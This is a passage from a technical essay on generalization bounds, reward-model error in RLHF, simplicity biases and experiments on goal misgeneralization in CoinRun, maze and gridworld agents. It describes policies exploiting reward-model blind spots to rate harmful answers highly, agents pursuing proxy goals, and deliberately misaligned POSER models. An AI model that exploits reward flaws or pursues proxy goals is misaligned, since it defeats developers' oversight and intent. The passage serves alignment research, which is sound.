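Even when stronger assumptions make learning possible, it can still require many examples. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David and Urner, shows that the total number of examples needed grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even when the two distributions are very closely related and a small class of rules contains a perfect one for the new distribution. Most of these examples can be unlabelled, however.

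#### The bounds in practice

Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, reviewed 25 published bounds of this general type. Twenty-two contained a term that nobody can estimate without labels from the new source, most often some version of the joint error. None of the 25 papers computed the value of its whole bound.

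Breitholtz and Johansson then computed four bounds for neural networks on two tasks, recognizing digits and classifying chest X-rays. They chose tasks with covariate shift and *overlap*, which means that every input that can occur in use can also occur in training. Even under these favourable conditions, all four bounds were vacuous with ordinary priors. Some became informative when the prior came from a network partly trained on separate data, a method Lotfi and colleagues also used to get their lowest bounds for images. The tightest bound without an unknowable term weighted each training example by its density ratio. That bound is valid only if the assumptions hold, and they point out that no statistical test can verify covariate shift.

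### Searching for a simple alternative

The labelling in the odd-and-even example is strange. Someone who had seen only zeros at the odd points would hardly guess that the even points are all ones. The impossibility theorems cover every possible labelling, including strange ones like this, but a preference for simplicity could exclude such labellings.

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, turn this idea into a bound. They accept that no bound is possible without assumptions. Theirs is roughly that if every reasonably simple labelling consistent with the training data would imply a low error on the new data, then the error probably is low. The method has three steps:

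1. Take a trained classifier and unlabelled inputs from the new source.
2. Train a second model, the *critic*, to agree with the classifier on the training source and disagree with it as much as possible on the new one.
3. Treat the critic as if it were the correct labelling. The classifier's error in use is then at most its training-source error plus the increase in disagreement between the two sources, with a margin for sampling error.

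With 10,000 examples from each source, the margin is about 2.7 percentage points at 95% confidence. The bound is valid if the true labels don't increase the disagreement more than the critic does. In tests on many image datasets, the bound almost always held, and the few violations all involved one type of learned representation. It stayed informative even where accuracy fell by as much as 70%.

This method searches for a simple rival to the classifier that fits the training data equally well, and the bound becomes weak if the search finds one. Unlike the argument that training selects the simplest objective, the method doesn't assume that the classifier has learned the simplest rule, or even the right one. For an agent that goes right, the search should find the coin-seeking rule, and the bound should then correctly allow for the agent failing on every new level.

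Whether the method would find that rule depends on which critics it can consider. Rosenfeld and Garg use linear functions of the trained network's features. If a network has learned to go right without representing the coin, no linear function of its features will amount to seeking the coin, and the bound could be lower than the true error. The method may therefore work better for language models, which probably represent the intended concept even when they don't act on it.

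Training can also fail to find the worst-case critic. The critic either disagrees with the model on an input or doesn't, so gradient descent needs a smooth substitute for disagreement. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, prove that even perfectly optimizing the earlier substitutes can still miss the critic that disagrees most. Their replacement doesn't have this flaw and found more disagreement in almost 80% of their tests. In those cases, the earlier method would have given an error bound that was too low.

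### When optimization causes the shift

Training itself can also produce the new source, as it does in reward learning. Developers first fit a *reward model* to data about which behaviour people value, then train a policy to earn as much reward as possible according to that model. The policy will tend to visit situations the reward model rates highly, including any it overrates.

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) ask when a low error in the reward model guarantees a good policy. They measure error as the average difference between learned and true reward on the training data, as a fraction of the full range of rewards. They measure the policy by its regret, scaled from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst. A data distribution is *safe* for an error $\varepsilon$ and a regret $L$ if every reward model with error at most $\varepsilon$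 leads to a policy with regret below $L$.

#### A low enough error is sufficient

If every action in every state has some chance of appearing in the data, then for any $L$ above zero there is an error small enough to make the distribution safe. It is sufficient that

$$\varepsilon < \frac{c}{\sqrt2}\; D_{\min}\, L,$$

where $D_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest combination of state and action in the data, and $c$ is a property of the environment that is never more than 1. Fluri and colleagues prove that this requirement is within a factor of $\sqrt2$ of the weakest possible.

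Suppose the rarest combination has a probability of one in a million, we accept a regret of 0.1, and $c$ is 1. The reward model's average error then has to be below about 0.00000007. For a reward model with a 1,000-bit description and no training error, certifying this with the basic compression bound would take about $7\times10^{16}$ examples. Many of a language model's possible responses are far rarer than one in a million.

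#### No fixed error is sufficient for all data

The negative result uses the same arithmetic as the rare-situation example. Suppose some bad policy has a regret of at least $L$, and the states and actions it visits have a total probability below $\varepsilon$ in the data. A reward model could give the maximum reward to everything this policy does and be exactly right everywhere else. Its average error would be below $\varepsilon$, but the bad policy would be optimal according to it, so the data distribution is unsafe.

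In an online summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. Its reward model is trained on many refusals and harmful answers, but harmful answers can be written in countless styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space. Some style will be so rare in the data that the reward model could rate harmful answers in it highly with almost no effect on its average error, and a policy that finds this style will use it.

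Collecting better data may not be enough. If $\varepsilon$ is 1% and more than 100 bad policies each visit entirely different states and actions, every data distribution is unsafe, because at least one of those policies must visit states and actions that make up less than 1% of the data.

#### What regularization changes

Developers usually penalize a policy for moving too far from a trusted *reference policy*. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), they train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses, and the penalty is proportional to the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy.

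With such a penalty, Fluri and colleagues again find that a small enough error gives a guarantee, but a weaker one. The trained policy is sure to have less regret than the reference policy, provided the reference isn't already optimal once the penalty is included. The negative result also still holds. A data distribution is unsafe if the bad behaviour is rare enough in it, though the behaviour has to be rarer than it would without the penalty, by a factor that depends on the environment and the strength of the penalty. For RLHF, the distribution is unsafe if every prompt has some bad response to which the reference policy gives a very low probability.

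A short calculation shows why the penalty doesn't prevent this. Suppose true rewards run from 0 to 1, and a response with a true reward of 0 has probability $p$ under the reference policy. If the penalty has weight $\beta$, the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$, where $\hat r$ is the learned reward, and then rescales. For the bad response to dominate, its learned reward has to exceed the others by a little more than $\beta\ln(1/p)$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $p$ at one in a billion, that margin is about 2.1. A learned reward of 3.5 gives the bad response a probability of over 98%, but adds only 3.5 billionths to the reward model's average error on responses from the reference policy. A rarer response needs a larger mistake, but the required mistake grows only logarithmically in $1/p$, while its weight in the average shrinks in proportion to $p$.

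These worst-case results, like the twin argument, show that a bad reward model could have a low error, not that training is likely to produce one. Fluri's summary leaves open how much they explain of the failures seen in practice. But a rare mistake is much more likely to affect behaviour here than in the twin argument, because policy training searches for whatever the reward model overrates, while a twin's exception matters only if the inputs that trigger it happen to occur.

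### The reward-shift term

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derive a bound for RLHF that gives this problem a term of its own. It limits the difference between the score that developers measure for a policy and the score it would get from the true reward:

$$\text{difference} \;\le\; \text{sampling error} + \text{reward-shift error} + \text{clipping error}.$$

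The sampling error comes from testing on a limited number of prompts and responses. The clipping error arises because developers cap extreme values when they estimate the KL penalty. For the reward-shift error, Tang and colleagues prove the limit

$$\mathcal{C}\,\sqrt{L_{\text{train}}}, \qquad \mathcal{C} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\!\left[\left(\frac{D_{\text{policy}}}{D_{\text{train}}}\right)^{2}\right]}.$$

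$L_{\text{train}}$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the distribution its training data came from. The *coverage coefficient* $\mathcal{C}$ is the root mean square of the density ratio between the distribution of prompts and responses under the trained policy and the distribution the reward model learned from.

In the rare-situation example, where 0.1% becomes 50%, $\mathcal{C}$ is about 15.8. If the reward model is completely wrong about the rare situation and right about everything else, $L_{\text{train}}$ is 0.001 and the limit is 0.50, which matches the actual error. If we know only that $L_{\text{train}}$ is at most 0.01, the limit is 1.58, which is vacuous for rewards between 0 and 1.

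Developers usually don't know two things they would need to compute the reward-shift term. One is the true reward, since $L_{\text{train}}$ measures the distance from it. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that this distance typically can't be determined from comparisons between pairs of responses. In the standard model of such comparisons, people's choices depend only on the difference between the two responses' rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt would leave the data unchanged.

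The other is the coverage coefficient, which Tang and colleagues show is at most the product of one factor for the shift in prompts and another for the shift in responses. Developers can calculate how likely each policy is to produce a given response, but the second factor depends heavily on responses that the old policy almost never produced, so a sample from that policy gives a poor estimate. The second factor can also be very large. If the mean squared ratio is 1.1 at each token, independently of the others, the factor is about 190 million over a 200-token response, and its square root is about 14,000. Calculating the first factor requires knowing how common each kind of prompt will be in use. If users send a kind of prompt that never occurs in the source of the reward model's training data, the coefficient is infinite and the theorem doesn't apply.

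Tang and colleagues also give a PAC-Bayes version for policies chosen after seeing the test data. The KL divergence from the prior, which corresponds to description length, appears only in the sampling error, not in the limit on the reward-shift error. A policy with a shorter description therefore needs fewer test prompts for the same sampling error.

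## Whether training selects the shorter description

Like every compression bound, Tang and colleagues' PAC-Bayes guarantee holds regardless of how the developers found their policy, so it gives no reason to expect training to produce a model with a short description. Predicting a model's goals from simplicity also requires that one objective have a shorter description than its rivals under some code, and that training favour models with short descriptions under that same code.

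### The choice of code

The standard reply to worries about the first claim is the *invariance theorem*. Let $K_U(f)$ be the length of the shortest program that computes $f$ in the programming language $U$, and $K_V(f)$ the same for the language $V$. If both languages can express every computation, there is a constant $c$ such that, for every $f$,

$$|K_U(f) - K_V(f)| \le c.$$

To prove this, we put an interpreter for $V$, written in $U$, in front of any program written in $V$. This gives a program in $U$ that is longer by the length of the interpreter, which does not depend on $f$. The same argument works in the other direction, and $c$ is the length of the longer interpreter.

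A choice between two objectives depends on the difference between their description lengths, which the theorem allows to change by up to $2c$ between languages. A constant of a few hundred bits can therefore affect this choice, even though it hardly matters to the length of a billion-bit description. Suppose that seeking the coin takes 1,010 bits to describe in $U$ and going right takes 1,000, and that 300 of the 1,010 bits are a routine for recognizing coins. Let $V$ be the same language with this routine built in. Every program in $V$ starts with one extra bit that marks whether it uses the routine, and calling the routine takes nine more bits.

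| Objective | Length in $U$, bits | Length in $V$, bits |
|---|---|---|
| Go right | 1,000 | 1,001 |
| Seek the coin | 1,010 | 720 |

The constant for these two languages is only slightly above 300 bits, or about 40 characters of program text. Yet if each extra bit halves a model's weight, the odds change from a thousand to one in favour of going right to more than $10^{84}$ to one in favour of seeking the coin.

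*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) calls this dependence on the language the main limitation of Solomonoff's theory. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) adds that any actual predictor must correspond to some computable measure of description length, even if we accept Kolmogorov complexity as an objective measure of simplicity. For a neural network, that measure depends on the architecture and the training procedure, so we have to find out what it is.

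Musat proves one link between networks and programs. The theorem covers transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly and whose weights are multiples of a fixed step $\delta$. Among all such networks that compute a function $f$, the smallest weight norm satisfies

$$\min_\theta \frac{\|\theta\|_p^p}{\delta^p} \sim \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)},$$

where the left-hand side adds up the $p$-th powers of the weights, measured in steps, and $\sim$ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as $K(f)$ grows. Developers commonly use *weight decay*, which penalizes large weights, so this suggests that they are already penalizing long programs. It also connects program length to the sum of squares in Ge and colleagues' theorem.

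The link is too loose to rank objectives. The proof leaves an error that can grow in proportion to the norm, which is about 50,000 steps for a million-bit program, while the objectives in dispute differ by 10 or 50 bits. The result also applies only to the best possible network, which training may not find. Musat's preliminary work suggests that sampling network weights from the usual priors wouldn't give functions the probabilities that Solomonoff's prior assigns them.

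### Starting from a pretrained model

Pretraining changes the code much as the built-in coin routine does. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) note that a model's description length depends on the learner, because a learning algorithm can already contain knowledge about the task. Ebtekar and colleagues propose making this explicit by measuring the length of a program that can use all the information available beforehand.

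For a language model, one valid description of a new behaviour is a prompt that makes the pretrained model behave that way. This description doesn't need the 300 bits for recognizing coins, because the pretrained model can already do that. "Fetch the coin" and "go right" might each take ten or twenty bits to encode using the model's own predictions, and either could be shorter by a few bits.

As with pointers to existing concepts, this gives familiar proxies short descriptions as well as the intended objective. An objective that depends on an unfamiliar concept, such as a quirk of one laboratory's sensors, still needs a long description. Which of two objectives has the shorter description can therefore depend on the text a model was pretrained on. Qiu and colleagues' requential code can also start from any model that the sender and receiver share, so it could measure description length relative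 to a pretrained model. Even so, a short prompt for an objective doesn't show that fine-tuning would find that objective first.

### Training compared with random sampling

Suppose we repeatedly draw a network's parameters at random and keep only the networks that fit the training data perfectly. Functions that many parameter settings produce will turn up often, and some evidence suggests that these are mostly simple functions. If gradient descent found functions with about the same frequencies, we could treat it as sampling from a simplicity-weighted prior.

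Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this by training the same network a million times. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, adjusts the parameters using a few examples at a time. The network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units and learned to tell even from odd digits using 10,000 MNIST images. Two trained networks counted as the same function if they gave the same labels to 100 test images, which allows about $10^{30}$ functions. The researchers approximated random sampling with a Gaussian process, an approach that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks.

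Gradient descent and sampling agreed closely. A few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both methods, and the two probabilities for a given function typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for gradient descent and 1.61% for sampling. Functions with higher probability also tended to be simpler, as measured by how many inputs lie close to a change of label.

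A tenfold distortion is only 3.3 bits, so it would not cancel a ten-bit advantage. But the test images came from the same source as the training images, and two networks that agreed on all 100 test images counted as one function, even if they would have behaved quite differently after a distribution shift. The experiment therefore compares probabilities for groups of networks, and each group could contain several consistent objectives.

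The preference for simple functions also depends on the network's settings. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), by some of the same researchers, reviews evidence for this preference in networks that learn yes-or-no functions of binary inputs. With certain activation functions and large random weights, deep networks enter a "chaotic" regime where the preference disappears, and in the extreme case every function is equally likely. Developers don't usually use these settings.

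#### The volume hypothesis

The *volume hypothesis* is that networks generalize because, of the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well take up far more of the parameter space than those that generalize poorly. Chiang and colleagues named it in 2022 after finding that randomly sampled networks did about as well as trained ones.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced that finding to a poor choice of starting weights. With each method, gradient descent and random sampling, they produced 2,000 networks that correctly classified 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, test accuracy was 83.6% for gradient descent and 82.8% for random sampling. Those weights were so large that training almost stopped once the network fitted the examples. With standard starting weights, gradient descent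 reached 96.3%, while the accuracy of random sampling hardly changed. Gradient descent therefore found the best networks even though they took up only a small part of the space of possible networks.

*High entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion with larger training sets. It found that the most common kinds of network with low training loss usually generalized better than those produced by standard training, especially among narrow networks.

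Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict. They used small networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1, and estimated how many settings of the weights gave each combination of training and test accuracy. Their method takes a random walk through the settings and becomes steadily less likely to return to combinations that it has already visited often, which lets it reach very rare ones. Some runs took more than 600 hours. For their basic network of about 76,000 weights, the results were:

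| Dataset | Training images | Random sampling, test accuracy | Gradient descent, test accuracy | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

The gap usually shrank with more data, though for a deeper network on MNIST it rose from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 images. This reconciles the earlier results fairly well. It also shows that gradient descent had a substantial bias of its own even with 600 images, since the number of settings fell rapidly on either side of the most common accuracy.

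The implications for objectives are less clear. Pakman and colleagues point out that whether a network "generalizes well" depends on the test data as well as the training set. In CoinRun, a large volume of networks that generalize well on ordinary levels could consist mostly of networks that seek the coin or mostly of networks that go right.

#### Volume and density

Scherlis and Belrose give a formula that separates the two influences on the outcome. Let $A$ and $B$ be two regions of parameter space with low training loss, such as the coin-seekers and the right-goers. The odds that training ends in $A$ instead of $B$ are then

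$$\log_2\frac{\Pr(A)}{\Pr(B)} = \log_2\frac{\mu(A)}{\mu(B)} + \log_2\frac{d(A)}{d(B)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the probability that the random starting parameters lie in a region, and $d$ is the average factor by which training has multiplied the probability density there. The first term is the simplicity prior, and the second is the contribution of gradient descent. A ten-bit advantage in volume disappears if $d$ is about a thousand times larger for the other region.

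The strongest version of the volume hypothesis is that training is equivalent to sampling exactly from the Bayesian posterior, which would make the second term zero. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks, partly because gradient descent concentrates faster along steep directions than along shallow ones. They favour weaker versions, such as the claim that the first term is larger than the second. Their experiments with poisoned networks support this only indirectly, because the experiments measured volumes and not densities.

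Bushnaq's bound for networks also assumes a learner that updates by Bayes' rule, so how well it describes ordinary training depends on the same second term.

### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory also describes a Bayesian learner, and predicts which regions of parameter space it favours. Take a solution with the lowest loss in its neighbourhood, and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of it. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly as

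$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda},$$

and $\lambda$ is the *learning coefficient*. Each halving of the tolerance takes another $\lambda$ bits to locate a good enough setting. With one parameter $w$ and a loss of $w^2$, the settings within $\varepsilon$ lie between $-\sqrt\varepsilon$ and $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. If the loss is $w^4$, the valley is flatter and $\lambda$ is 1/4. An ordinary bowl-shaped minimum in $N$ parameters has $\lambda = N/2$, but in neural networks many changes to the parameters leave the loss as it was, which lowers $\lambda$.

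*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) connects this number to description length. It proves that a code for data exists whose extra length depends on $\lambda$ when the dataset is large. In experiments on the Pythia models, estimates of $\lambda$ correlated closely with how far the models could be compressed.

#### What changes as data grow

After $n$ examples, the learner's probability for a region is roughly proportional to $e^{-F}$, where

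$$F \approx nL + \lambda\ln n$$

and $L$ is the loss of the best solution in the region. Suppose one region has a loss of 0.11 and $\lambda = 10$, and another has a loss of 0.10 and $\lambda = 100$. With 10,000 examples, the second region's lower loss is worth 100 units of $F$, but its higher coefficient costs 829, so the learner strongly prefers the first. At about 104,000 examples, the two are equal. With a million, the lower loss is worth 10,000 units and the higher coefficient costs only 1,243, so the second region wins easily. The talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* compares this switch to a phase transition in physics.

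Marty and colleagues predict similar switches from description lengths. If a reliable feature takes 5,000 more bits to describe than a shortcut but saves 0.1 bits per example, a learner that minimizes total description length should switch to it after 50,000 examples. They tested the theory on coloured images of digits, where a network could predict the label from the digit's shape, its colour or a small watermark. The networks switched between features as the theory predicted.

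If two objectives both fit the training data, neither encodes it in fewer bits than the other, so in this second theory no amount of data triggers a switch between them. In singular learning theory, more data can even strengthen an existing preference. When $L$ is equal, the odds in favor of the region with the lower coefficient are about $n$ raised to the difference in coefficients, times a constant. If the proxy's coefficient is lower by 5, a million examples favor it by a factor of about $10^{30}$, or 100 bits.

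In the earlier mixture of two fixed predictors, the odds stayed at 1,024 to 1 throughout training. The odds between regions change because each region also contains settings that only approximate the solution at its centre. More data rule out the rougher approximations, which removes a larger share of one region than of the other.

#### Skalse's criticism

To turn this into a prediction about goals, we would need to know which objective has the lower coefficient. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Joar Skalse, who also worked on the experiments with Mingard, argues that the theory can't be used to predict which functions a network tends to learn. Those functions depend on the prior over parameters and on the *parameter-function map*, the rule for which function each parameter setting computes, and the theory's general results leave out the details of both.

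Skalse's example is a learner for polynomials that favours a complicated one over the simplest one that fits. We can make the same point with a single parameter. Suppose every training example has $x = 1$ and a noisy label with mean 1, and the learner uses

$$f_w(x) = w + (1-w)x^4 + w^2(w-1).$$

At $w = 0$ this function is $x^4$, and at $w = 1$ it is the constant 1. Both fit the data as well as any function can, but they disagree almost everywhere else. The expected squared error exceeds its minimum by $w^4(w-1)^2$, so the coefficient is 1/4 at $x^4$ and 1/2 at the constant. With equal prior weight on every $w$ in an interval around these values, the learner gives $x^4$ roughly 30 times the weight of the constant after a million examples. If we swap $w$ and $1-w$ in the first two terms, the theory applies equally well, but the constant gets more weight than $x^4$.

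Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, accepted that such learners exist. In Murfet's view, the theory comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than examples *can* generalize, but is far from explaining why neural networks in particular do. It reduces the second problem to explaining why networks trained on natural data have low values of the loss, the learning coefficient and one other quantity. Murfet pointed out that $\lambda$ measures how much information it takes to refine a solution within a given model, so it needn't agree with the length of the shortest program.

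Carroll, who had written an introduction to the theory, called the polynomial example pathological and expected $\lambda$ and program length to correlate in practice. Skalse agreed that they almost certainly do in neural networks, but said this is an additional assumption about networks, not a result of the theory. Little technical disagreement remained, since both accept that the theory needs further facts about neural networks before it can predict which functions they favour. Predicting an objective also requires such facts.

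Another commenter thought that people underestimate how much gradient descent differs from Bayesian sampling. Networks that can learn a general rule for modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around like a clock) sometimes memorize the examples instead. The commenter argued that this is inexplicable unless the two processes are very different. Skalse replied that a Bayesian sampler would also memorize some of the time, so the strength of the evidence depends on how often memorization occurs.

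### What existing estimates can resolve

Suppose we wanted to know which of two trained networks has the shorter description, one that seeks coins or one that goes right. Qiu and colleagues' estimates have a 1% error, which makes them far too imprecise to detect a 50-bit difference between whole models.

Estimates of local volume have a similar problem. Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume around a network by moving from it in random directions and measuring how far they can go before its behaviour changes noticeably. The estimates from individual directions vary over thousands or even millions of orders of magnitude, while a 50-bit difference is only about 15 orders of magnitude in volume. The largest estimate nearly determines the result. The method can greatly underestimate a volume, but it almost never overestimates one by much.

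The estimate is therefore in effect a lower limit on the volume, and so an upper limit on the description length, like the size of a compressed file. If one network has an upper limit of 5,000 bits and the other 5,050, the second could still have the shorter description. Some of the errors might cancel if the two networks are similar, but not necessarily to within 50 bits.

As with Bushnaq's regions, we can attribute a volume to one objective only if we also measure behaviour on levels where that objective and the alternatives would lead to different actions.

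The learning coefficient would have to be estimated with similar precision. With a million examples, a difference of 1 in $\lambda$ corresponds to about 20 bits, so resolving a ten-bit difference requires estimating each coefficient to well within half a unit. For a model with 31 million parameters, the coefficient could be as high as 15 million. The coefficient also depends on how the training loss changes near a solution, so networks with the same objective but different internal mechanisms could have different coefficients.

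The closest practical tests came from EleutherAI, the research group where Scherlis and Belrose developed their method. Its researchers used POSER, a benchmark that includes models deliberately trained to be misaligned. They expected these models to have smaller local volumes, because adding noise to their weights might disrupt their strategies more easily. But the misaligned models changed slightly less on average than the aligned ones, and the measurement separated the two groups poorly. Adding noise to the models' internal activations separated them much better. The tests show that local volume can fail to reflect an important difference in behaviour, although they weren't a clean comparison of consistent objectives.

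In separate experiments, EleutherAI found that local volume didn't predict learning well either. Networks with the ReLU activation function had similar volumes to those with GELU, but more of the GELU networks learned to generalize on modular addition. EleutherAI doubted that any single measure of complexity could capture a network's inductive bias, and stopped this line of research.

Training many networks and counting the results, as Mingard and colleagues did, gives much finer resolution. If training produces 1,024 right-goers for every coin-seeker, about ten coin-seekers should appear among 10,000 agents, and testing the agents on levels that distinguish the two goals would identify them. But at a 20-bit disadvantage, only about one run in a million should produce a coin-seeker, and at 50 bits we would almost certainly see none. The counts would also measure the combined effect of volume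 and density, so they couldn't show that right-goers were common *because* their descriptions were shorter.

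## Experiments on which objective a network learns

Researchers can count how often training produces each objective only in an environment where tests can distinguish the objectives. Langosco and colleagues built several in 2022, and their coin game remains the standard example. They didn't measure how complex the objectives were, and few researchers have in later experiments, so in most cases we can only ask afterwards whether simplicity would have predicted the outcome.

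### The coin game and the mazes

CoinRun generates its levels at random, with varied obstacles and enemies, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a route. Langosco and colleagues trained agents from the screen image on levels where the coin was always beside a wall at the right end, then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

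"Go right" looks like the simpler rule, but a further test showed that one training run can produce two different proxies. The agents had an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions near the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. When the experimenters made the wall passable, the actor went through it and kept going right in all 114 trials, past the positions the critic valued most. Anyone who predicts that training finds the simplest objective therefore has to specify which part of the agent they mean.

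In a maze game, an agent playing a mouse was trained to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. In a second maze, the reward during training was a yellow diagonal line at a random place, so position was no longer a clue. The agent then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

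Colour may be the simpler feature for such a network, because a single pixel shows it. But if the agent had preferred the line, someone could have argued just as easily that edges are simple for image networks. We also can't convert the 89% into a difference in bits, because it describes a trained agent's choices, not the share of training runs that ended with each objective.

The third game, Keys and Chests, gives a reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so nearly every key was worth collecting. When keys outnumbered chests two to one, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. It sometimes tried to reach the keys displayed in its inventory at the top of the screen. "Collect keys" isn't obviously simpler than "open chests". Langosco and colleagues suggest another reason for this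 proxy: an agent comes across keys more often than it gets the reward for a chest.

### Adding levels that distinguish the objectives

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in a small share of the levels. Randomizing its position in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further.

Adding these levels changes the source that a generalization bound covers. When the coin is always at the right-hand end, an agent that goes right makes no errors, so a bound on its error can't exclude it. When 2% of the levels are randomized, the same agent fails on slightly less than 2% of the source, because it sometimes runs into a coin by accident. Suppose an agent has a 1,000-bit description and makes no mistakes on 500,000 such levels. The basic compression bound limits its true error to 2.6%, so the agent could still fail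 on every new randomized level. McAllester's tighter bound for models with no training mistakes limits the error to about 0.28%, so the agent can fail on at most about 14% of new randomized levels. The tighter bound helps to exclude the proxy, but only because the developers knew which levels to add. They could also have tested the agent directly on more of those levels.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tested much smaller shares of distinguishing levels in three similar games. With ordinary training, agents pursued the proxy until these levels made up about 10% of the training levels in two of the games and about 1% in the third. Below these thresholds, agents learned the proxy even though the two objectives were no longer strictly consistent, since the intended one earned slightly more reward.

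This could be because training is biased towards the proxy strongly enough to outweigh a small loss of reward, or because the agents had not yet had enough practice on the rare levels. Training for much longer helped slightly in one game. We can't use the paper's theorem to decide between these explanations, because inductive bias was deliberately left out of it.

A method that kept replaying and modifying the levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score did much better. With that score calculated exactly for each level, the method resisted goal misgeneralization at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000. It worked by showing the agent distinguishing levels far more often, which again changes the training data but not the network's preference for simplicity.

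### Measuring complexity while the objective changes

The most direct measurement so far is in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026), which extends singular learning theory to reinforcement learning by replacing prediction loss with regret. The theory predicts that learning starts with simple, high-regret policies and moves in sudden steps to complex, low-regret ones. The learning coefficient measures a policy's complexity.

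They tested this on a mouse in an open grid of 11 by 11 squares. With only 14,520 possible positions of mouse and cheese, they could calculate the regret exactly. In one run, the cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of the episodes and at a random place in the rest. The mouse's policy went through three stages:

1. It moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was.
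2. It moved towards the top left region, passing through the cheese if it could do so on the way.
3. It went straight to the cheese.

At each transition, regret dropped sharply and the estimated learning coefficient rose sharply. Across 25 runs, the estimate was about 28 in the first stage and higher in later stages. So the corner-seeking policy was simpler by this measure than the cheese-seeking one, and the agent learned it first, as the theory predicted.

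The theory also offers an explanation for the thresholds in the earlier games. An idealized Bayesian learner should switch to the more complex policy after about $n^*$ episodes, where

$$\frac{n^*}{\ln n^*} = \frac{\text{difference in learning coefficient}}{\text{difference in regret}}.$$

Suppose the coefficients differ by 30. If the difference in regret is 0.01, the switch comes after about 31,000 episodes. If the distinguishing levels are ten times rarer, the difference in regret falls to about 0.001 and the switch comes after about 386,000 episodes.

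But the experiment doesn't show which of two fully consistent objectives a network will learn. Levels with the cheese away from the corner gave the agent a reason to change its policy, and they also helped determine the coefficients, which depend on the regret over the training levels. If the cheese were always in the corner, both policies could have different coefficients. A less theoretical explanation for the order of the stages is that heading for the corner is an easy first improvement on moving at random.

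Another of their results makes it harder to assign a complexity to an objective. During the third stage, the estimated coefficient gradually fell in every run while the policy hardly changed, as the parameters moved to a simpler way of producing the same behaviour. Elliott and colleagues also note that nobody has yet worked out exactly how gradient descent relates to the Bayesian learner in the theory.

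### Two examples from Shah and colleagues

Two further examples from 2022 show how much the description of the rules matters. In the first, Monster Gridworld by Shah and colleagues, an agent earns a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. Shields protect the agent, and each destroys one monster. The agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, so shields were worth collecting. In episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields instead of apples.

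The agent's behaviour was between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters". Simplicity seems to predict the mistake of following the first rule, which is shorter, but the agent collected fewer shields and more apples than it would have under that rule. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

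The other example used Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, with no further training. Its prompt contained ten worked dialogues, each about an expression with exactly two unknowns, such as $x + y - 3$. In each dialogue, the model asks the user for the value of each unknown and then gives the answer. Gopher also did well with one unknown or three. When there were none, as in $6 + 2$, it tended to ask a needless question such as "What's 6?" before answering.

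Here a preference for short rules seems to predict the wrong result. The rule "ask for each unknown, then answer" covers all the examples, while Gopher's behaviour requires the extra clause "but ask at least one question". The extra clause may still have added little length for Gopher, since the model's first turn was a question in every example dialogue. A rule's length again depends on the choice of code, and nobody measured the length of either rule relative to what Gopher had already learned.

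Shah and colleagues say their framework doesn't predict which goal a model will learn, only that more than one is possible. They also designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization, so the examples provide little evidence of how common it is.

### A different goal or a failure to see

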